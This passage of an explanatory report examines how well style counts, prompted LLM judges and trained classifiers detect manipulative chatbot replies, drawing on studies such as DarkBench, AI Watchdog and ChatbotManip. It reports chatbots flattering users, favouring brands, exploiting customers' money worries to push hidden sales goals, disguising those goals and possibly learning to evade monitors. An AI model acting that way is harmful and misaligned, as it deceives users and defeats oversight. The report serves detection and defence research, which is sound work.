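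A style measure too crude to judge single replies could still help a developer compare two versions of a model. Suppose the developer runs the same 5,000 prompts through the old and new versions, and the number of replies with a phrase like "what a brilliant question" rises from 200 to 300. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about 22, so a rise of 100 is a clear sign that the update changed the model's tone. Even without knowing which of the 300 compliments were deserved, the developer can see that someone should read a sample before release.

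But counting compliments would only detect flattery. The count would not change if the model became too agreeable by endorsing more bad plans in the same calm tone. To catch that, the developer would need prompts that contain a known mistake, and a person or program to judge whether the replies point it out.

### Where a propaganda benchmark drew the line

Propaganda researchers have faced the same problem with news articles. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues organised a competition, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), in which programs had to find propaganda in articles and name the technique used. Professional annotators labelled 8,981 snippets in 536 articles, using a list of 14 techniques. Some of these depend heavily on wording, such as loaded language, name-calling and slogans. Others are faults of reasoning, such as straw men, false either-or choices, and blaming a complex event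 on one cause.

The organisers included only techniques that annotators could judge from the article itself. They left out card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side, because identifying it would require comparing several sources. A detector could therefore get a perfect score on this benchmark without being able to recognise card stacking, the technique closest to the reply about the Northbank loan.

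Even some of the techniques they kept seem to need outside knowledge. One example of exaggeration or minimisation in the paper is a report that Donald Trump had said the coronavirus "risk to the American people remains very low". The wording is calm, and whether it minimises the risk depends on how large the risk was. Another example is the claim that the Second World War would never have happened if France had not declared war on Germany, and a reader needs some history to see what is wrong with it.

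Builders who use this data should check accuracy on each technique separately. The competition's measure for naming techniques counts every snippet equally, so common techniques affect the score most, and loaded language was about twice as common as name-calling, the next most common. Suppose 60 percent of the snippets use techniques that depend on wording and the rest are faulty arguments. A program that correctly names 80 percent of the first group but only 20 percent of the second would score 56 percent overall, and that figure alone wouldn't show how badly it does on arguments.

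The annotators did not find the task easy either. In a pilot, many snippets were spotted by only one of two annotators, so Da San Martino and colleagues added a stage in which both annotators discussed doubtful cases with a third person. A program's mistakes on the subtler techniques may therefore come partly from uncertain labels.

### The most that wording can reveal

It is possible to state exactly how far any detector can get with a given set of features. Let P(x) be the share of manipulative replies whose features have the value x, and Q(x) the share of honest replies with that value. If the detector flags every reply whose features fall in some set S, its recall is the sum of P(x) over S and its false positive rate is the sum of Q(x) over S. Therefore

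recall − false positive rate = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)), summed over the values in S.

This sum is largest when S contains every value that is more common among manipulative replies, and no others. The maximum is called the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all values.

The factor of ½ is there because P and Q each add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences between them have equal totals, and only the positive ones count towards the maximum. A distance of 0 means the two kinds of reply have identical features, and a distance of 1 means they never overlap.

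Suppose the only feature is the number of compliments in a reply:

| Compliments | Manipulative replies | Honest replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | −20 points |
| One | 25% | 15% | +10 points |
| Two or more | 15% | 5% | +10 points |

The distance is half of 20 + 10 + 10, or 20 points. Flagging every reply with at least one compliment gives a recall of 40 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent, a gap of 20 points. No other threshold or algorithm can widen this gap using this feature alone, and more training data would not help. A detector using this feature with a recall of 90 percent would have a false positive rate of at least 70 percent.

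Now suppose that 30 percent of manipulative replies carry clear markers, such as guilt trips or teasers, and that a detector catches 90 percent of these. The other 70 percent read just like honest replies, so the detector flags them at the same background rate as honest ones, say 5 percent. Then

recall = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305.

The detector catches 30.5 percent of manipulative replies. Even if it caught every one that contains stylistic markers, recall would rise only to 33.5 percent. Its AUC could not exceed 0.65, because it can only guess between a manipulative reply without markers and an honest one. If 1 percent of replies were manipulative, only about 6 percent of its flags would be correct.

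The same detector could appear to perform very well in testing. If the builder collected manipulative examples by searching for guilt trips and teasers, every example in the test set would contain a marker, and the measured recall would be 90 percent. To measure the real recall, the builder would need manipulative replies identified in another way, for example by checking claims against the facts.

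Nobody seems to have measured what share of manipulative replies contain such markers. The share must vary widely between products. It would be high in the audit of companion apps and could be close to zero in a shopping assistant that favours certain brands.

### Could a trained model find subtler traces?

The calculation assumes that the unmarked replies look just like honest ones, which may be too pessimistic. A reply that leaves out the drawbacks of a loan may contain fewer words like "but" and "however". A model that agrees too readily may begin more of its replies with "Yes". A reader wouldn't take either as a sign of manipulation, but a neural network trained on thousands of examples might combine many small differences like these into a useful score.

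The total variation distance between two classes of complete texts is at least as large as the distance between any features computed from them, because computing features can discard differences but can't create them. If a detector based on compliments fails, compliments are a poor feature, but the wording may still contain other differences. The gap between a detector's recall and its false positive rate on fresh examples is evidence only that the distance between the complete texts is at least that large.

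However, more sensitive features can't separate replies that are word for word the same, such as the Northbank sentence when there is a hidden fee and when there isn't. How much this matters depends on how often the same wording appears in both situations. This is likely to be common in short recommendations and reassurances, and less common in long replies.

The detector may also learn the wrong difference. The easiest way to collect manipulative replies is to instruct a model to manipulate people. A classifier trained to separate those replies from the model's ordinary ones could do very well just by recognising how the model writes under that instruction. A chatbot that has picked up a habit of agreeing with users has received no such instruction and may write quite differently. Nofar and colleagues' clickbait data has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o wrote the clickbait but not the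 other examples.

A fairer experiment would keep everything constant except the facts. The builder could write several hundred pairs of product descriptions, one with a serious drawback and one without, and ask a model for a short recommendation of each product that mentions only its advantages. The recommendation would mislead a buyer in the first case and be reasonable in the second. If a classifier could tell the two sets apart on new products, and on replies from a model not used in its training, that would be good evidence of a real trace. The paired replies by Shi and colleagues are a useful example because they match in length and tone, but eleven pairs are far too few to train or test a classifier.

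Even a real trace might not last. Developers update their models often, and the endings that annoyed GPT-4o users were worded differently from those that annoyed people a few months later. If a developer used the detector's score to train the chatbot, it could also learn to add words like "however" to its recommendations and still leave out the fee.

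## Using monitors that read for meaning

In the Northbank example, the user had pasted in all five loan offers, so a monitor that read the whole conversation could find the hidden fee and compare the costs. An LLM judge, a large language model instructed to decide whether a text shows a described behaviour, can in principle do this. In tests so far, some judges have caught most of the manipulation but also flagged a lot of harmless text, and in one recent test they did worse than a count of words.

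### How a judge is built

A judge needs no training examples. The builder writes a prompt that defines each behaviour, adds the conversation, and specifies the format of the verdict. For example, the prompt in *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogue, has the model answer "Yes" or "No" to whether there is manipulation, then name the main manipulator by speaker label, then pick the techniques from a fixed list using only the exact terms. A program can read such answers without interpreting them. A second version of the prompt adds five solved examples, three with manipulation and two without.

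A monitor that answers only yes or no gives its builder no threshold to adjust. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a study of customer-service chatbots, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) got scores from some judges by reading the probability of the answer "Yes", and from others by asking for a likelihood from 0 to 100.

The prompt can also include instructions on how the judge should reason. In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had the model consider what each speaker intends, and it missed fewer cases of manipulation.

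Before anyone relies on a judge's verdicts, people should label a sample of the same conversations without seeing those verdicts. The two sets of labels have to be compared separately for each category, because a judge can be excellent at one and poor at another.

### DarkBench and its three judges

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used judges to measure six dark patterns in 14 language models. The newest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The researchers wrote prompts designed to elicit each pattern, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results, for a total of 660 prompts. One asks the model to talk to the user every day. Because the prompts were designed this way, the rates don't measure how often models show these patterns in ordinary use.

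Three judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) assessed all 9,240 replies. Three people also labelled 1,680 examples. The table shows how often each judge found each pattern, with an estimate of how often the people did.

| Pattern | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias: favouring the developer's own products | 15% | 19% | 29% | 14% |
| User retention: fostering a sense of friendship | 49% | 73% | 77% | 67% |
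| Sycophancy: bending the truth to suit the user's beliefs | 4% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Anthropomorphism: posing as a person | 18% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Harmful generation: producing harmful content | 56% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 49% | 66% | 79% | 52% |
| Average | 32% | 43% | 48% | 35% |

The paper does not report the rates at which people marked conversations, but they can be estimated from its agreement figures. For sneaking, the GPT-4o judge caught 95 percent of the cases people had marked, agreed with them on 72 percent of conversations, and had a Jaccard coefficient with them of 0.64. For every 100 cases people marked, the judge therefore caught 95 and added about 48 of its own, since 95 / 148 = 0.64. The 5 it missed and the 48 it added make 53 disagreements. Since disagreements were 28 percent of all conversations, there were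 about 190 conversations for every 100 that people marked, which means people marked about 52 percent.

The paper's main result, that dark patterns appeared in 48 percent of conversations, matches the GPT-4o judge's average. The figure would have been about 35 percent based on human judgments and 32 percent with Claude as the only judge.

A weak judge can still agree with people most of the time, just as a weak classifier can have high accuracy. Claude agreed with people about sycophancy in 95 percent of conversations but caught only 43 percent of the conversations they had marked as sycophantic. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with them about 92 percent of the time.

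Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two labellers, was at least 0.90 between every judge and people for harmful generation. It was between 0.42 and 0.56 for sneaking, and between 0.44 and 0.49 for brand bias. Sneaking has to be detected by meaning, because a reader must compare a rephrased sentence with the original to tell whether the opinion has changed. The judges had both texts and still disagreed with people fairly often.

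Comparisons between models were more consistent across the three judges than the rates themselves. All three gave the four Claude models the lowest averages, but those averages differed from judge to judge. An imperfect judge or a crude count of compliments can therefore still help a developer compare two versions of a model, provided it makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

Judge models may also favour replies from their own model family. Kran and colleagues report that Gemini rated replies from Gemini models as less brand-biased than the other two judges did. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini found brand bias in 14 percent of those replies and GPT-4o in 32 percent, but Claude, which is also from a different family, found it in only 11 percent.

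### AI Watchdog: from 92 percent to 80 percent

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, August 2026) tested a judge during live conversations. The monitor appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat window and barks when it detects a dark pattern. 150 people used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In 10 of the chatbot's 28 turns, a script instructed it to use one of five dark patterns, which were all the DarkBench categories except user retention.

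To choose a judge, the researchers compared nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 90 turns each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct came first, with 92 percent accuracy, 85 percent precision and 93 percent recall. It found 28 of the 30 scripted patterns and wrongly flagged five of the other 60 turns. The weakest model found all 30, but only because it flagged 84 of the 90 turns.

In the study itself, the chosen judge agreed with the script on only about 80 percent of turns. Averaged over the five groups of participants, it raised 4.42 false alarms and missed 1.27 scripted patterns per person. It therefore found 10 − 1.27 = 8.73 of the ten, so that

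precision = 8.73 / (8.73 + 4.42) = 0.66

recall = 8.73 / 10 = 0.87.

The false positive rate changed most, rising from 5 in 60 turns (8 percent) to 4.42 in 18 (25 percent). Part of the drop in accuracy is expected, because the best score among nine models on a small test is usually a little inflated by luck. Conversations with 150 different people were probably also more varied than the three runs of each task used to select the model.

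The script does not reliably show which turns contain a dark pattern, because GPT-4o did not always follow its instructions and could flatter someone without being told to. Two of the researchers coded 150 random turns without knowing the script's instructions. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 turns that were scripted to have one, and in 2 of the 99 that were not.

These results suggest that the judge was right not to flag some of the scripted patterns it was counted as missing, because about one per person never appeared. But it still raised many false alarms. At the coders' rates, each person saw about 8.8 scripted and 0.4 unscripted dark patterns, 9.2 in all, while the judge raised about 13.2 alarms. Even if it had caught all 9.2, its precision would have been only about 70 percent.

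### How much of this was reading for meaning?

The definitions that Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave their judge partly describe style. Sycophancy included hollow flattery such as "You're so insightful!" Brand bias included writing several sentences about one option and only one about the other, or using clearly warmer adjectives for one of them. Anthropomorphism included claims to feelings or memories. A program that counted sentences and searched for set phrases might have caught many of these.

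The chatbot's instructions used the same cues. GPT-4o had to describe the favoured option warmly in two or three sentences and the alternative in exactly one plain sentence. The judge was therefore looking for the features that the chatbot had been told to produce, which should make the task easier than detecting brand bias in real-world use.

One brand-bias choice was between two real hotels in Paris, and the favoured one had lower ratings and a higher price. The judge's definition of brand bias doesn't mention ratings or prices, so the judge would still flag the response if the warmly described hotel were the better one. It would not flag a chatbot that recommended the worse hotel in a balanced tone.

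The other two definitions depend more on meaning. Sneaking meant introducing a topic the user had not raised as though it followed naturally, so a judge has to compare the response with what the user wrote. Harmful generation included false statements presented as fact, and a judge needs to know the subject to recognise them.

The same category name can also have different definitions. DarkBench defines sycophancy as being even slightly untruthful to reinforce what the user believes. A reply that calmly endorses a user's conspiracy theory meets that definition without containing hollow flattery, while a sincere-sounding compliment on a good plan may be hollow flattery without meeting the definition.

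### What the warnings changed

Poonsiriwong and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help, and two read about dark patterns beforehand. The last two received warnings during the chat. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings, and the other had to answer them in writing.

People without help followed 71.7 percent of the steered suggestions. Those who saw dismissable warnings followed 53.7 percent, the only statistically significant reduction. The group that had to write an answer followed 63.0 percent, and the two groups that had read about dark patterns followed about 60 percent. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who could dismiss the warnings.

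Participants could also flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80 percent never did. On average, people with dismissible warnings flagged 4.3 percent of the scripted patterns, and people without help flagged 3.7 percent. The warnings seem to have changed what people chose without making them more likely to report manipulation.

Following fewer suggestions is an improvement only if the suggestions were bad. About a third of the judge's alarms were on turns with no scripted pattern. People also made choices on neutral turns, but the paper does not report whether the warnings affected those choices, so people may have become warier of everything the chatbot suggested. The hotel result is better evidence of protection because one option was plainly worse, but with 30 people per group, it amounts to only a handful of decisions.

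Few monitors have had even this much testing with users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe SHIELD, a 2025 system that detects companion chatbots' manipulative attempts to keep users engaged and produces warnings. Its developers tested it on synthetic single-turn conversations, so the tests can't show whether it works on relationships that develop over weeks.

A newer prototype, described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), gives users more detail. It highlights the manipulative wording in a reply, names the tactic, explains it in one sentence and suggests a hidden incentive that may be behind it. Highlighting suits guilt trips and flattery, but it can't show omissions, such as a fee the chatbot never mentioned.

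### Small trained classifiers and large prompted judges

Running a large model on every message is expensive, so it matters whether a small classifier could do the same job. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. For the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B wrote conversations between a user and a chatbot that was told to use one of seven manipulative tactics, to be persuasive, or to be helpful. Seven people labelled 553 of these conversations and found manipulation in 84 percent of those with a manipulative tactic, 75 percent of those meant only to be persuasive, and 10 percent of the helpful ones.

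The best prompted judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best small classifier used BERT to turn each sentence into an embedding and a second, small network to process the embeddings in order. Averaged over all the labels, their F1 scores were 0.62 and 0.61, which Contro and colleagues call comparable. Their scores differ more on individual labels. The last column gives the agreement between human labellers as Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

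| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 | Small classifier, F1 | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any manipulation | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Peer pressure | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gaslighting | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Negging (undermining the user's self-esteem) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

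The small classifier was hardly useful for telling whether a conversation was manipulative at all. Between 67 and 76 percent of the conversations were manipulative, depending on which of the paper's two descriptions of the data is right. Flagging every conversation would give an F1 between 0.80 and 0.86, about the same as the classifier's 0.81. Only Gemini's 0.91 is clearly better.

The small classifier did worst on reciprocity pressure, where the chatbot does the user a small favour before asking for something. It found 21 percent of the cases, while Gemini found 44 percent. The favour and the request can each be ordinary, but their order and the connection between them make them manipulative. Negging and guilt-tripping were also hard, but because the human annotators often disagreed about them.

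Contro and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors is reliable enough for real oversight. Their data is also easier to classify than real conversations in one respect, because most of the chatbots had instructions to manipulate and every user was simulated.

### Older tests on film dialogue

Before collections of manipulative chatbot conversations existed, researchers tested judges on *MentalManip* (2024), a set of dialogues from film scripts. According to Contro and colleagues, its builders used key phrases and a BERT classifier to find them. Manipulation in ordinary wording was therefore less likely to get into the test.

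*Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) tested GPT-4o on the dialogues on which all three human reviewers had agreed. Prompted without examples, GPT-4o found 95 percent of the manipulative dialogues, with precision and accuracy both at 74 percent. These figures imply that about 69 percent of the dialogues were manipulative, so flagging every dialogue would have been about 69 percent accurate. They also imply that GPT-4o flagged about 73 percent of the harmless dialogues.

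Naming the technique was much harder. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports results for denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation under four prompting methods. Recall never exceeded 14 percent, and for feigned innocence it was between 2 and 4 percent. Someone who feigns innocence well sounds just like an innocent person, so a judge needs to know what the person did.

These models are at least two generations out of date, and film characters manipulate each other in ways a shopping assistant would not. Still, the results suggest that a judge that finds nearly all the manipulation may do so by flagging nearly all dialogue as manipulative.

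### The same reply to a different customer

Jiang and colleagues provide the most informative comparison of style and meaning. They studied chatbots on business websites, which businesses can give a sales goal that customers never see. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

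For each of 540 everyday decisions, the researchers first recorded which option a model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to push the other option. Each customer message mentioned a vulnerability, such as being anxious or short of money, or stated the opposite. The experiment produced 619,600 replies from 15 models. Fourteen of the models pushed the option they were assigned, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it. The other model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed its assigned option in about 2 percent of replies at most.

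The researchers then tested whether detectors could find exploitative pushes, which steer the customer towards the goal by using what the customer has disclosed. Word counts were fairly good at picking them out from all the other replies, with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86. But many of those other replies were not pushing anything. When the detectors had to separate exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk, which argues from the merits of the option, the results were different:

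| Detector | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0.50 |
| Three small prompted judges | 52–53% | 0.54–0.55 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash as prompted judges | 62% | 0.64–0.67 |
| Counts of words and word pairs in the reply | 64% | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, given the reply | 79% | 0.87 |
| DeBERTa, given the customer's message and the reply | 83% | 0.91 |

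Word counts can thus detect pushiness but mostly miss exploitation. A trained language model does much better, and not only by memorising phrases. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the replies and banned the most revealing phrases, such as "since you" and "given your", the trained detectors' AUC fell by only about 0.03.

In a further test, the researchers kept each reply the same but reversed the customer's disclosure, for example changing "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to "Money is not an issue for me right now", and had the replies labelled again. The label changed for 4,226 replies. A detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance on these. DeBERTa was right 96 percent of the time when it also had the message. This is the Northbank problem, except that the missing information was available and a small trained model could use it.

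Prompted judges did poorly as detectors, even though prompted judges also produced the labels. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, labelled every reply, and the detection tests used only replies on which they agreed. Where the two human annotators also agreed with each other, they agreed with the judges' labels 96 percent of the time. But the labelling prompt asked about exploitation sentence by sentence, while the judges in the table answered one question about the whole reply. A more careful prompt would probably have improved their scores considerably. The trained detectors also had the advantage of learning from thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test.

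The trained detectors worked well on chatbots absent from their training data, but less well on kinds of vulnerability left out of that data. Detectors trained without one kind had an AUC of 0.73 on it, compared with 0.84 for detectors trained on the same amount of data covering all four. A builder who relies on a trained detector therefore has to identify the vulnerabilities before training, whereas adding one to a judge's prompt takes a sentence.

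### What a judge still cannot see

A judge can use only the conversation and what it learned in training. That should be enough to detect the false balance about the moon landing, since any capable model will have learned that the landing happened. To detect the undisclosed promotion of the Alto 3, the judge also needs access to current prices.

Hidden aims are even harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell a push that came from a business's secret goal from one the model had made without being instructed to. The trained detectors reached an AUC of about 0.95 when the chatbot pursued the goal openly. When the business told the chatbot to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, their AUC fell to 0.61 on the models used in training and 0.53 on new ones. The prompted judges scored below 0.5. The two human annotators did little better, correctly classifying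 56 and 66 percent of 50 such replies.

Training on examples of hidden goals raised the AUC on new models to 0.84, so the replies did contain some trace of the goals. But that trace depends on how the chatbot hides the goal, and an auditor may not know which instructions a business has used. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their chatbots' sales goals. Auditors could then look up the goals, which are difficult to infer from replies.

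Long conversations are a practical problem for these monitors. AI Watchdog's judge read one exchange at a time, so it would have missed the connection when the user mentioned two months' savings early on and asked about resigning much later. Giving the judge the whole history at every turn would fix this, but in a conversation of 20 exchanges it would have to read 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 exchanges instead of 20. Giving it summaries of earlier exchanges would reduce the reading, but the summaries may leave out the savings.

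A judge also has to read conversations that people consider private. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 percent of participants rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They chose an open-weight model so that a later version might run on the user's own device. But the model has 70 billion parameters, which makes it too large for most people's computers, and in the study it ran on the researchers' server. Privacy is therefore one of the better arguments for small trained classifiers.

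Even a perfect monitor would measure attempts at manipulation, not their effects. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment with 10,101 participants in which the frequency of a model's manipulation attempts did not reliably predict their success. If a developer trains a chatbot to avoid being flagged by a monitor, the chatbot may also learn to manipulate people in ways the monitor does not detect.

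### Putting a style filter in front of the judge

An obvious way to save money is to run a cheap style detector on every reply and send only the flagged ones to the judge. The system then catches a manipulative reply only if both parts flag it:

system recall = filter's recall × judge's recall on the replies it receives.

The second factor cannot exceed 1, so the system can never find a larger share of the manipulation than the filter does, however good the judge is.

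The invented style detector caught 30.5 percent of manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest ones. Suppose it acts as a filter for a judge that catches 90 percent of the manipulative replies it reads and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones, regardless of the filter's result. Out of 100,000 replies, 1,000 of them manipulative, the filter sends the judge 305 manipulative replies and 4,950 honest ones, and the judge catches about 275 of the 305.

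| Design | Replies the judge reads | Manipulation caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style filter, then judge | 5,255 | 275 | 248 | 53% |
| Judge on everything | 100,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Style filter, then judge, plus 5,000 random replies from the rest | 10,255 | 308 | 496 | 38% |

The filter cuts the judge's work by 95 percent and makes the flags more precise. Whoever runs the system can see these benefits, but its records don't show the 725 replies it missed. Even a perfect judge would raise the number caught only to 305, because the filter removes the rest before the judge reads them.

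Lowering the filter's threshold does not help much. In that example, 70 percent of manipulative replies read just like honest ones. Even if the filter caught all of the other 30 percent, reaching 95 percent recall would require it to send the judge a share f of the replies that read like honest ones, where 0.30 + 0.70f = 0.95. That makes f about 0.93, so the filter would also send the judge about 93 percent of the honest replies and save it almost no work.

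Judging every reply removes the cap but leaves many false alarms. At 15 percent precision, the flags are better used to choose what people should read next than to warn users or punish anyone. The judge's own misses also stay hidden unless people check some of the replies it passed.

The third design keeps the filter but also has the judge read a random sample of the replies the filter rejected. Of 94,745 rejected replies, 695 are manipulative, so a sample of 5,000 contains about 37, and the judge catches about 33. If people check the flags and confirm those 33, the operator can estimate that the filter rejected at least 33 × 94,745 / 5,000 ≈ 625 manipulative replies. The sample adds little to the total caught, but it shows that the filter misses more than twice as many manipulative replies as the system finds.

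How much a filter misses depends on what it looks for. A simple style filter might miss little in a companion app but nearly everything in a shopping assistant that favours certain brands. Jiang and colleagues propose a first stage trained to find exploitative pushes in general, followed by a detector that checks for exploitation and a separate step to determine who set the goal. Their trained first-stage detectors had an AUC of 0.94 or more, so a builder could set a low threshold and still keep many replies from reaching the second stage. When about 9 percent of the replies were exploitative pushes, precision averaged over all levels of recall was between 67 and 69 percent, much better than guessing but still leaving many flags for people to check.
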